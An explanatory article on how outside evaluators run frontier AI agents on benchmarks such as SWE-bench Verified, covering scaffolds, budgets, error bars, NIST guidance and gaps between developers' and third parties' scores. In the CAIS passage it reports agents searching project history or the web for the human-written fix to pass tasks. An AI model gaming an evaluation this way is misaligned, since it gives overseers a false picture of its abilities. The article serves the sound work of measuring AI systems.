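# Independent evaluators of AI agents: how outside organisations run frontier models on public benchmarks

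## What outside evaluators do, and how a model is run on an agent benchmark

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish test scores when they release a new model. Outside evaluators are organisations that test models they did not develop. Their results are third-party scores, which readers can compare with the developer's own first-party scores. When Epoch AI (2024), a research non-profit, opened its benchmarking hub, it gave the usual reason for outside testing, which is that people in the field often rely on developers' own claims about what their models can do.

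Much of this testing now uses agent benchmarks. An ordinary benchmark marks a model's answer to a question, while an agent benchmark gives the model a task on a computer, such as repairing a program or finding something on the web. The model uses tools to work through the task over many steps, and a fixed rule then determines whether it succeeded. Because a model only takes in text (or images) and produces text, it needs software called a scaffold to pass its commands to a computer and return the results. The scaffold consists of prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. Anthropic calls the combination of model and scaffold an "agent".

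### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real software repairs, is a good example because so many model developers and outsiders have run it. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed", but its workings are typical. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the projects' maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each repair and kept the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. A year later, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each task (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They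 rejected 68.3%, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the rest.

One of the 500 is about SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user passed the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` to a function called `kernS`, which stopped with an error because it used a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. The user's report contains little more than the code that triggers the error and the error message.

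To turn this into a test, an evaluator needs a harness, the software that sets the tasks, runs the agents and records the scores. The harness starts a container, a closed-off Linux environment with its own files, and copies into it the version of SymPy from before the repair. In the runs behind Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's history from after the issue because it contains the human solution. The agent has to find the relevant code in a large codebase. In the original SWE-bench, the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the average human repair touches 33 lines.

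The scaffold then sends the model a prompt with the text of the issue, a description of the tools and some rules. The model replies with some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next command. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and much-copied scaffold built for this benchmark. It gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, search commands that return at most 50 results, and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors.

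The model decides what to do inside the loop. Anthropic described a typical attempt by its Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a task whose issue, like the SymPy one, included steps to reproduce the fault. The model looked through the folders, wrote a short script to trigger the error, ran it and saw the error. It then edited the source code, ran the script again to check the fix, and submitted after 12 steps. Other attempts took more than 100 turns, and some continued until the model had no room left for more text. Evaluators therefore set budgets. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and when the money ran out, the scaffold submitted whatever edits the model had made. Of the 286 tasks their agent solved with GPT-4 Turbo, 20 ended this way.

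The submission is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The harness applies it to the codebase, and a grader then determines whether the attempt passed. A grader can be a set of tests, a rule, a model or a person. Here it is two sets of unit tests, small programs that check the behaviour of other programs. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human repair and passed after it. For the SymPy task, the test calls `kernS` on the user's expression and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the human repair, and must still pass so that the agent's patch doesn't break something else. An attempt passes only if every test in both sets passes, and the agent never sees the tests. A benchmark score is the percentage of tasks the agent solved, usually from one attempt at each.

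Because the tests are hidden, an agent can finish its run normally and still fail. OpenAI gives an example from the original SWE-bench, a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue describes a setting called `copy` that has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the maintainers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read. A model could fix the fault sensibly and still score zero.

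The harness also saves a transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote, did and saw during the attempt. The score records only whether the attempt passed or failed.

### Why a score belongs to a configuration

At most of the steps above, someone other than the model makes a choice that affects the score. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The model solved 18.0% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 11.0% with a plain Linux shell. OpenAI found a wider spread on the public leaderboard for the same subset, where GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved files for the model to read and 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR.

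Those figures date from 2024, but scaffolds still matter. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits (a token is a chunk of text, roughly a short word), reran key models, and reported significantly better performance. The SWE-bench team, which uses one very small scaffold for all models, warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of that scaffold may not be comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them through a dedicated tool-calling channel.

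The number of attempts also affects the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using one of their scaffolds. It solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. From the same runs, they estimated that it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Any of these three figures could be reported as the model's score on the benchmark.

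A benchmark score describes a model and its configuration, which is everything fixed for the run besides the tasks: the exact model version, the scaffold, the reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it acts), the budgets, the number of attempts and the API provider (the company whose servers ran the model). El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that an agent evaluation measures these settings as well as the model. They add that a failed attempt may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than the model's lack of ability.

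Outside checks on a developer's own score are useful mainly because the developer picks the configuration and has an obvious interest in a good result. The developer may also pick the tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the others would not run reliably on their systems. Even careful, honest measurements can differ widely. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 57.6% when DeepSeek tested it with a scaffold called Agentless, but 33% when Epoch AI tested it with its own tools. Outsiders cannot always trace the cause of such a gap. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Anthropic claimed 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16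 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings but could not trace the exact cause, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature they used.

A third-party score can understate a model's ability, because the developer has usually done more elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. Brand and Denain saw models fail tasks in Epoch AI's runs because the models could not operate the tools provided. They also point out that developers tune their models to some scaffolds more than to others. The advantage of a third-party evaluation is that one organisation can put many developers' models through the same procedure.

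### Who the outside evaluators are

Epoch AI, a research non-profit, runs SWE-bench Verified and several mathematics and science benchmarks itself. It uses Inspect, an open-source harness from the British government's AI Security Institute. METR, another non-profit, times skilled people on software and research tasks and runs agents on the same tasks. It then estimates how long a task can take people before an agent's chance of completing it falls to 50%.

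The best example from a university team is Princeton's *HAL* (Holistic Agent Leaderboard), which covers nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. It has 26,597 recorded attempts and lists the cost of each run beside its accuracy. The team has paused adding new models while it studies how reliable agents are, so HAL is a poor source of results for the latest models.

Some benchmark developers run their own leaderboards. The SWE-bench team tests models with mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model a command line and no other tools. It also lists all kinds of systems that other people have built around models. The ARC Prize Foundation runs models on its ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of puzzles and, in the latest version, small games without instructions.

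Some outside evaluators are companies. Artificial Analysis runs models on a range of benchmarks and combines the results into a single index score for each model. Scale AI, which also sells training data to developers, runs leaderboards that include SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks. Vals AI focuses on professional work such as law, finance and software.

Governments have their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs models on tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, sometimes before the models are released. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), tests American and foreign models for capabilities and security weaknesses. Outside evaluators differ in who funds them and how much access developers give them.

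A site that publishes a leaderboard may not have run any of the evaluations itself. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* leaderboard ranked 90 models, and by the site's own count all 90 results were self-reported and none were verified. Such a page is a useful index of first-party scores. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and also collects results from official leaderboards and other primary sources. Its hub keeps the two in separate databases and gives the origin of each collected figure. Epoch AI says it knows less about the methods behind the collected results, so anyone who quotes "Epoch's score" for a model should check which database it came from.

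### How exact a score is

A model that solves 80% of 484 tasks would have done a little better or worse on another 484 tasks of the same kind, and probably also on the same tasks the next day. The standard error is the expected size of this chance variation. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. At a score of 80% the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 484) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% interval, about 3.6 points either way, so from 76.4% to 83.6%. If an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 in 100 intervals made like this would contain the model's true rate of success.

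Scores on small benchmarks are much less precise. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which the HAL team drew at random to save money. At a score of 70% on 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.5 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 13 points either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort leads the board at 72%, and the same model without that setting is second at 68%, a difference of two tasks (36 against 34).

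Because both runs faced the same 50 tasks, such a gap should be judged by comparing their results task by task. Suppose the two runs agreed on 48 tasks and only the high-effort run solved the other two. For a two-task gap, this is the strongest possible evidence in favour of the high-effort run, yet it is about as surprising as a coin landing the same way twice. If the runs disagreed on ten tasks, with the high-effort run solving six and the other run four, the evidence would be weaker still.

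Miller recommends this kind of paired calculation in general. For each task, subtract one model's result from the other's, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and compute the standard error of those differences. The gain comes from the fact that models tend to find the same tasks hard, so that luck in the choice of tasks partly cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A reader who has only the two models' total scores cannot calculate the covariance between their results and has to leave it out. For two models near 80% on 484 tasks, the standard error of the difference is then 2.6 points, so a gap must reach about 5 points to be significant at the 5% level. Task-by-task results can give a smaller standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard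 error of the difference is about the same as that of one model alone. Under this rule of thumb, the threshold in the example falls to about 3.6 points.

Wang also separates two sources of chance that the formula combines, the choice of tasks and the variation in a model's behaviour from one run to the next. Repeating a run measures only the second. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. (Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word.) The best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The attempts usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

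For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler of the two scaffolds, the ten scores averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The formula gives 2.1 points for the same score on 500 tasks, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, and rerunning the same tasks could not have removed it. This uncertainty matters to someone who wants to know how good the model is at repairing software in general, but not to someone who cares only about these 500 repairs.

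Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the variation that comes from the model. Bjarnason and colleagues still found differences between runs, because the software that serves the models is not perfectly repeatable. DeepSWE-preview's score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had advised against this setting in 2024, arguing that it changes the behaviour under test. Averaging over several runs is sounder but expensive. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues shows that detecting a gain of 2 points requires about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point requires about 36.

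Few evaluators can pay for that. HAL has a single run for nearly every entry on its 50-task board. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the exceptions. Its two runs average 61%, plus or minus 7 points, so one scored 54% and the other 68%. HAL's front page lists the model at 68%.

Even the standard error of 1.8 points for Epoch AI's 484 tasks may be too small. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but Brand and Denain found that nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, the web framework Django. A model that handles Django code well will tend to pass many of those tasks. Miller's correction for grouped questions made the standard error up to three times as large on reading tests where many questions share a passage. It is unclear how much the correction would add for SWE-bench Verified, and Wang's rule of thumb does not account for grouping.

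Error bars also mean different things on different leaderboards. Epoch AI draws one standard error in each direction, a range that covers the true value only about two times in three. HAL draws bars from the lowest to the highest score across its runs, and omits them when there was only one run.

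## How evaluators choose models, tasks and settings

Before a run starts, the evaluator decides which models to test, which tasks to set, and which tools and limits to allow. All of these decisions can change a score, but an error bar doesn't reflect them because it covers only chance. Several outside evaluators publish their decisions in enough detail to compare.

### Which models get tested

Epoch AI prioritises leading releases from the main AI labs because it mainly wants to track the best performance available. It is also interested in the best models with downloadable weights (which anyone with enough hardware can run), models from outside the United States, and models whose training compute it can estimate, so that it can study how performance varies with openness, country and training compute. It tests only the chat versions of models, which developers have trained to follow instructions,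 and not the base models they are built from.

Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run itself, so it has none for PaLM or Gopher, two older Google language models that it counts as internal-only. The SWE-bench team may have faced the same limit in February 2026, when it reran its leaderboard on the current generation of models. OpenAI's best coding model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, was missing, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, guessed that OpenAI had not yet made it available through its API. The top entry on an outside leaderboard is the best of the models the evaluator could run, and a missing model may be better.

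Evaluators also want to publish results quickly. Epoch AI said in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) that it would in many cases add results on the day a model came out. But tests on release day are less reliable, especially for models with open weights, which many competing companies serve from their own computers. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers and found that the providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Some providers returned empty or cut-off responses, and some allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. Providers tend to fix such bugs over time, so an early score may be too low because of the provider rather than the model.

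The developer's own API would be the natural reference, but its data security guarantees are often weaker, and an evaluator with secret test questions may not want to send them there. In practice, staff try third-party providers until they can reproduce known scores. Epoch AI describes this as laborious and costly, and as one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long.

Cost also limits the number of repeats. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but used only four runs each in its study of providers. Agent benchmarks cost far more per task. Vals AI lists an average of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, running one model at one setting through the 500 tasks costs about $645 for one pass and over $10,000 for 16.

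### Which benchmarks

Epoch AI began with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because they were convenient to run, widely used and not yet saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. As MATH Level 5 approached saturation, Epoch AI added a harder set of mathematics problems, then FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

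Epoch AI uses different criteria for results that it collects from outside leaderboards. It looks for benchmarks that capture economically valuable work, that their administrators run rigorously, that practitioners refer to, and that would be too expensive for Epoch AI to run itself. This division of labour is sensible, but the benchmarks closest to paid work tend to be the expensive ones, so Epoch AI depends on their creators to check the submitted results.

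SWE-bench Verified has since become saturated as well. On September 1, 2026, the three best models on the Vals AI board scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so only four of the 500 tasks separated first from third. Vals AI has archived the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that tracks models on a public dashboard, has moved to SWE-Bench Pro for the same reason.

A composite index lets an evaluator replace saturated benchmarks and still publish a single headline score. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the evaluations in its Intelligence Index, removed one, and shifted the weights towards agent tasks. In September, with version 4.3, it replaced the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also raised the weight of evaluations with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, to make the index harder for developers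 to game. In that version, agent tasks counted for 30% of the total and coding for 20%. Version 5.0, as Raschka describes it, has nine evaluations in four categories that count for 25% each. Because a model's score can change between versions even if the model hasn't changed, only scores from the same version are comparable.

In Epoch AI's own composite index, the choice of settings matters more than the choice of weights. For each benchmark, Epoch uses a model's highest score across all the reasoning efforts and providers tested, because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This is reasonable if Epoch has tested every model at about the same number of settings. Otherwise, models with more runs have an advantage, because they have more chances to get a high score by luck.

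### Epoch AI's protocol for SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 do not run reliably on its systems, typically because their tests need network access or because the old version of the project conflicts with the supporting software the task specifies. Epoch AI also changed the list of tests for one task it kept. Developers have dropped tasks in the same way, although Anthropic later repaired the faulty ones and ran all 500.

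Leaving out 16 tasks makes little difference to the score. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard without them, it fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that solved every other task and none of the 16 would gain 3.2 points. That is unlikely, since models on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

The prompt is short. It describes the issue and the tools, gives the token budget, and says not to change the tests. This rule is there because the patch has to pass the project's own tests, so an agent that renamed a method and updated the tests to match would fail even though its changes were coherent.

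The scaffold is a simple loop that reminds the model after each turn how many tokens it has left. The model has a tool for running commands, a text editor in Anthropic's format, and a patch tool in OpenAI's format. Epoch AI chose these formats because they belong to the two leading APIs for coding models, have public specifications, and have changed little over several generations of models. Other developers often adopt them, but a model trained on neither may be at a disadvantage.

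Besides cutting off the network and the later project history, Epoch AI sets a budget, which has two limits. A model may use 2 million uncached tokens, which covers the new text it reads and everything it writes, including its reasoning. It may also read 20 million cached tokens, meaning text from earlier in the conversation that the provider has already processed and stored. The second limit has to be much larger because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back on every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, then after n turns the model has read about

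k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total, which grows with the square of the number of turns. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn has produced a conversation of 200,000 tokens after 200 turns, a tenth of the uncached limit. By then it has read about 20 million tokens and is at the cached limit. Epoch AI checks both limits after each turn, and a model that has passed either one must submit its work as it stands. It reports that this happens only in pathological cases, such as a model stuck in a loop. For comparison, Claude Opus 5 used an average of 1.09 million tokens per task in the Vals AI runs.

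### The upgrade of February 2026

Most of this protocol dates from version 2.0.0, the overhaul of February 12, 2026. Epoch AI did not say in its changelog how many points the rerun models gained. The closest available figures are second-hand, from gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an anonymous blog post relaying a thread by Epoch AI. It gives GPT-5.1 a score of 68% on Epoch AI's scaffold, against the 76.3% that OpenAI reported. This compares Epoch AI's result with OpenAI's rather than Epoch AI's old setup with its new one, so the size of the gain remains unknown.

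Scores rose even though the models were the same, so the old setup must have held them back. The earlier scores may have been accurate for the configuration that produced them, but they understated what the models could do. Anyone who joins old and new scores into one trend line will count Epoch AI's engineering work as progress in AI. By default, Epoch AI's chart now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. This avoids the problem but shortens the history, because Epoch AI reran only some of the models.

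The upgrade also casts doubt on older gaps between Epoch AI's scores and those reported by developers, such as the gap of almost 25 points for DeepSeek's R1-0528. Some of that gap could come from weaknesses in the old scaffold that Epoch AI has since fixed. Readers can't tell how much from the changelog, because the scaffold, environments and limits all changed at once.

On February 13 Epoch AI made smaller revisions. It added Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as alternative scaffolds, and corrected an error in how it counted reasoning tokens for Google's models. It does not expect these changes to affect existing scores.

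### How other evaluators run their agents

The SWE-bench team uses an even simpler setup, mini-SWE-agent, for every model on its Bash Only board. SWE-bench now shows this board as the default view of SWE-bench Verified and marks runs that the team performed or checked directly. Willison points out that every model gets the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), which he considers important for a fair comparison. However, this means the board doesn't measure how much a better prompt or scaffold would improve a model's results.

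Reasoning effort is less uniform. In the February 2026 results, nine of the top ten entries had the label "high reasoning". The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which came fourth with 75.6%, behind its predecessor Claude Opus 4.5 with 76.8%. The gap is six tasks in 500, well within chance, and their effort labels differ, so it is only weak evidence that the older model is better.

CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the organisation runs the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Its scaffold, Terminus-2, also has only a command line. CAIS collected transcripts in which agents searched the project's history for the human-written fix or fetched the fixed code from the web. It now moves the history to a hidden folder, gives the agent a fresh history with a single entry, and restores the original only for grading. It blocks five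 GitHub addresses and leaves the rest of the web open, which is a looser restriction than Epoch AI's. CAIS warns that more capable models may find other ways to game the evaluation.

CAIS limits time instead of tokens, giving an agent 100 minutes per task on a machine with 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. The type of limit can affect scores. A time limit gives a model fewer turns if its provider is slow, and a dollar limit, like the $4 per task in the original SWE-agent runs, gives an expensive model fewer turns than a cheap one. A token limit avoids both effects but favours models that write concisely.

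Vals AI also used mini-SWE-agent for SWE-bench Verified, the same scaffold as the SWE-bench team. Alongside the scores, it reports the average cost, tokens and time per task. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 9 minutes 37 seconds per task.

Artificial Analysis covers many kinds of work, and its settings differ between evaluations. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions and repeats, the scoring method, the use of tools and whether the test set is private for each evaluation. In GDPval-AA, one of its agent evaluations, models create the kinds of documents, slides and spreadsheets that professionals produce. They work in the company's own scaffold, Stirrup, with a command line and a web browser, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. With no fixed answer key, a judge compares two models' outputs without knowing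 which model made which, and Artificial Analysis uses the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. Because these ratings depend on the opponents, the company freezes each model's rating at the time of evaluation to keep the index stable.

The table compares the settings. A dash means no data.

| Evaluator and benchmark | Scaffold | Reasoning effort | Attempts | Budget per task | Technical errors |
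|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Own loop with command line, editor and patch tool; some runs in Claude Code or Codex | – | – | 2M uncached and 20M cached tokens | Resolved before publication, except in pathological cases |
| SWE-bench, Bash Only | mini-SWE-agent | "High" for nine of the top ten in February 2026 | – | – | – |
| CAIS, SWE-Bench Pro | Terminus-2 | "xhigh" for the GPT-5.4 models | – | 100 minutes | – |
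| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | – | – | Average use listed: cost, tokens, time | – |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Varies; Stirrup on GDPval-AA | Separate entries for different settings | Listed for each evaluation | – | – |

The last column covers failures that are not the model's fault, such as an overloaded provider refusing a request. In its study of providers, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times before counting it as failed, because it was measuring the providers. On its public hub, it makes sure no errors remain before it reports a score, apart from the pathological cases. The choice of rule can affect a score as much as sampling error does. If an evaluator counted ten such failures among 484 tasks as wrong, a model that would have solved all ten would lose 2.1 points.

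### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

All of these evaluators use a common scaffold for at least part of their work. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI argues that a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models. To find out what the best systems can do, an evaluator has to use leading products such as Claude Code, which take more engineering and are harder to reproduce. An evaluator who builds a special scaffold for each model also risks adjusting it until the score on that benchmark goes up.

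However, using the same setup for every model can still put some at a disadvantage. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives every model the same instructions and accepts answers only in the requested format. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on these four-option questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because its answers often had the wrong format. That score is fair for someone who needs answers in a fixed format, but it greatly understates what the model knows about science.

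CAIS handles the problem by checking its setup against a developer's. It ran three GPT-5.4 models in Codex, and its scores differed from those OpenAI reported by 0.3 to 3.7 points. This suggests that its tasks and grading work properly, and that much of any larger gap in its regular runs comes from Terminus-2.

### NIST AI 800-2

The American government has begun to turn such practices into guidance. On January 30, 2026, US CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST called it an initial public draft in the accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. It was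 apparently still a draft in July 2026, when a group of governments published guidance that built on it and linked to the January text.

The NIST draft has nine practices in three groups, the first of which covers objectives and the choice of benchmarks. According to the summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results, and then whether each benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy.

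The second group covers the run. Evaluators should design a protocol that allows comparison between models, resembles real use and controls costs, and they should document its settings. The Box Commons, an organisation that promotes safety credentials for AI agents, says in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that for agents these settings include the scaffold, the budget in tokens, time or money, and the conditions for stopping an open-ended task. Smith reports that CAISI considers internet access an especially important choice because a model may find the answers online.

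The third group is about reporting. Evaluators should give standard errors or confidence intervals, share evaluation details, consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft also lists releasing transcripts, but only as an emerging practice.

Some commenters wanted NIST's draft to say more about repeating evaluations. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models objected that the draft treats the number of attempts per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. They argue that two agents with the same average can differ in a way that matters to users, because one may fail the same tasks every time, which users can learn to avoid, while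 the other fails different tasks on each run. The Box Commons complained that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and has no guidance on when to repeat it, although developers keep updating their models.

The July guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Agent evaluations are formally outside the document's scope, but the network says many of the practices apply to them too. It says evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of their code, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the number of trials and whether the developer's safeguards were on.

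The network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings for this purpose should do so on tasks that are not used for the final result. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score.

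Keeping tuning tasks separate from scoring tasks protects against tuning a scaffold to the test, but it makes the final score less precise. Only about 97 to 145 of Epoch AI's 484 tasks would remain for the final score, and for a model scoring 80%, the standard error would rise from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.1. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more, so an evaluator with a large benchmark could set aside a smaller share for tuning.

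The network also advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, since a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. The advice is sound, and CAIS and Epoch AI both do something similar, but it can make outside scores less independent. An evaluator who looks for bugs only until a low score matches the developer's will fix the errors that lower scores but miss some that raise them. To avoid this, evaluators would have to check matching scores and surprisingly high ones as carefully as low ones.

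## Developers' scores set beside outside runs

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI has compared developers' scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond with its own. It used one model from each of eight developers, choosing the best that it had also tested itself. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. None of the eight published scores differed significantly from Epoch's, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

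| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
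| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the gap divided by the standard error. For GPT-5 that is

z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55

If the model's true score were 84.5%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 59% of the time, so OpenAI's figure is consistent with the outside one.

However, the test would have missed a fairly large exaggeration. A gap becomes significant at the 5% level when it reaches 1.96 standard errors, which is 4.3 points for GPT-5 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. OpenAI could have published 88.7% for GPT-5 and still passed. Epoch AI also looked for signs that developers had used majority voting, where a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts. It found none, but a boost of two or three points from voting would not have shown up.

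Both sides used the same questions, so a paired comparison would have been more precise. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and across all seven the developers' scores are higher by an average of 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The difference could be a slight tilt in the developers' favour or just chance, and it is small either way.

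The choice of one model per developer matters more. Anthropic's entry is Claude Opus 4.1, with a gap of 1.7 points. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores were ten points apart. That gap is more than three standard errors, so it would have easily failed the test. Eight close matches therefore don't rule out occasional large gaps, even on a benchmark with few settings that evaluators could choose differently.

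### SWE-Bench Pro

Agent benchmarks leave many more decisions to whoever runs them, and the gaps are larger. Scale AI created SWE-Bench Pro and also runs models on its public tasks. The table compares the results on its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, with the developers' figures and with CAIS's runs using its usual scaffold, Terminus-2. OpenAI's figures come from its *Introducing GPT-5.4*, released with the model in March 2026, and Google's come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, published in February 2026. The figures for Claude are Anthropic's, as CAIS quotes them.

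| Model | Developer (%) | Scale Labs (%) | CAIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 45.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 46.1 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6 | 29.9 | – |

Scale Labs ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in mini-SWE-agent and the other two in SWE-agent. The 95% intervals for most of its scores are about 3.6 points either way. Its scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are within that margin of the developers' figures, one slightly above and the other slightly below. Its score for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 8.1 points below the developer's figure, a larger gap than chance would normally produce.

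The gap of almost 26 points for GPT-5.2 is probably not a sign of misconduct, because the two runs may have used different settings. Google DeepMind's table gives OpenAI's 55.6% as the result at "xhigh" reasoning effort, while Scale's leaderboard lists 29.9% with no effort label. The leaderboard also mixes two kinds of runs. Most allowed an agent 250 turns with no cost limit, but some had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns. The error margin on Scale's entry also looks wrong. It is 2.15 points, exactly the same as for three models that scored around 10%, whereas the usual formula gives 3.3 for a score of 29.9%. Without knowing how Scale ran the model, readers can't treat the two scores as evidence about OpenAI's honesty.

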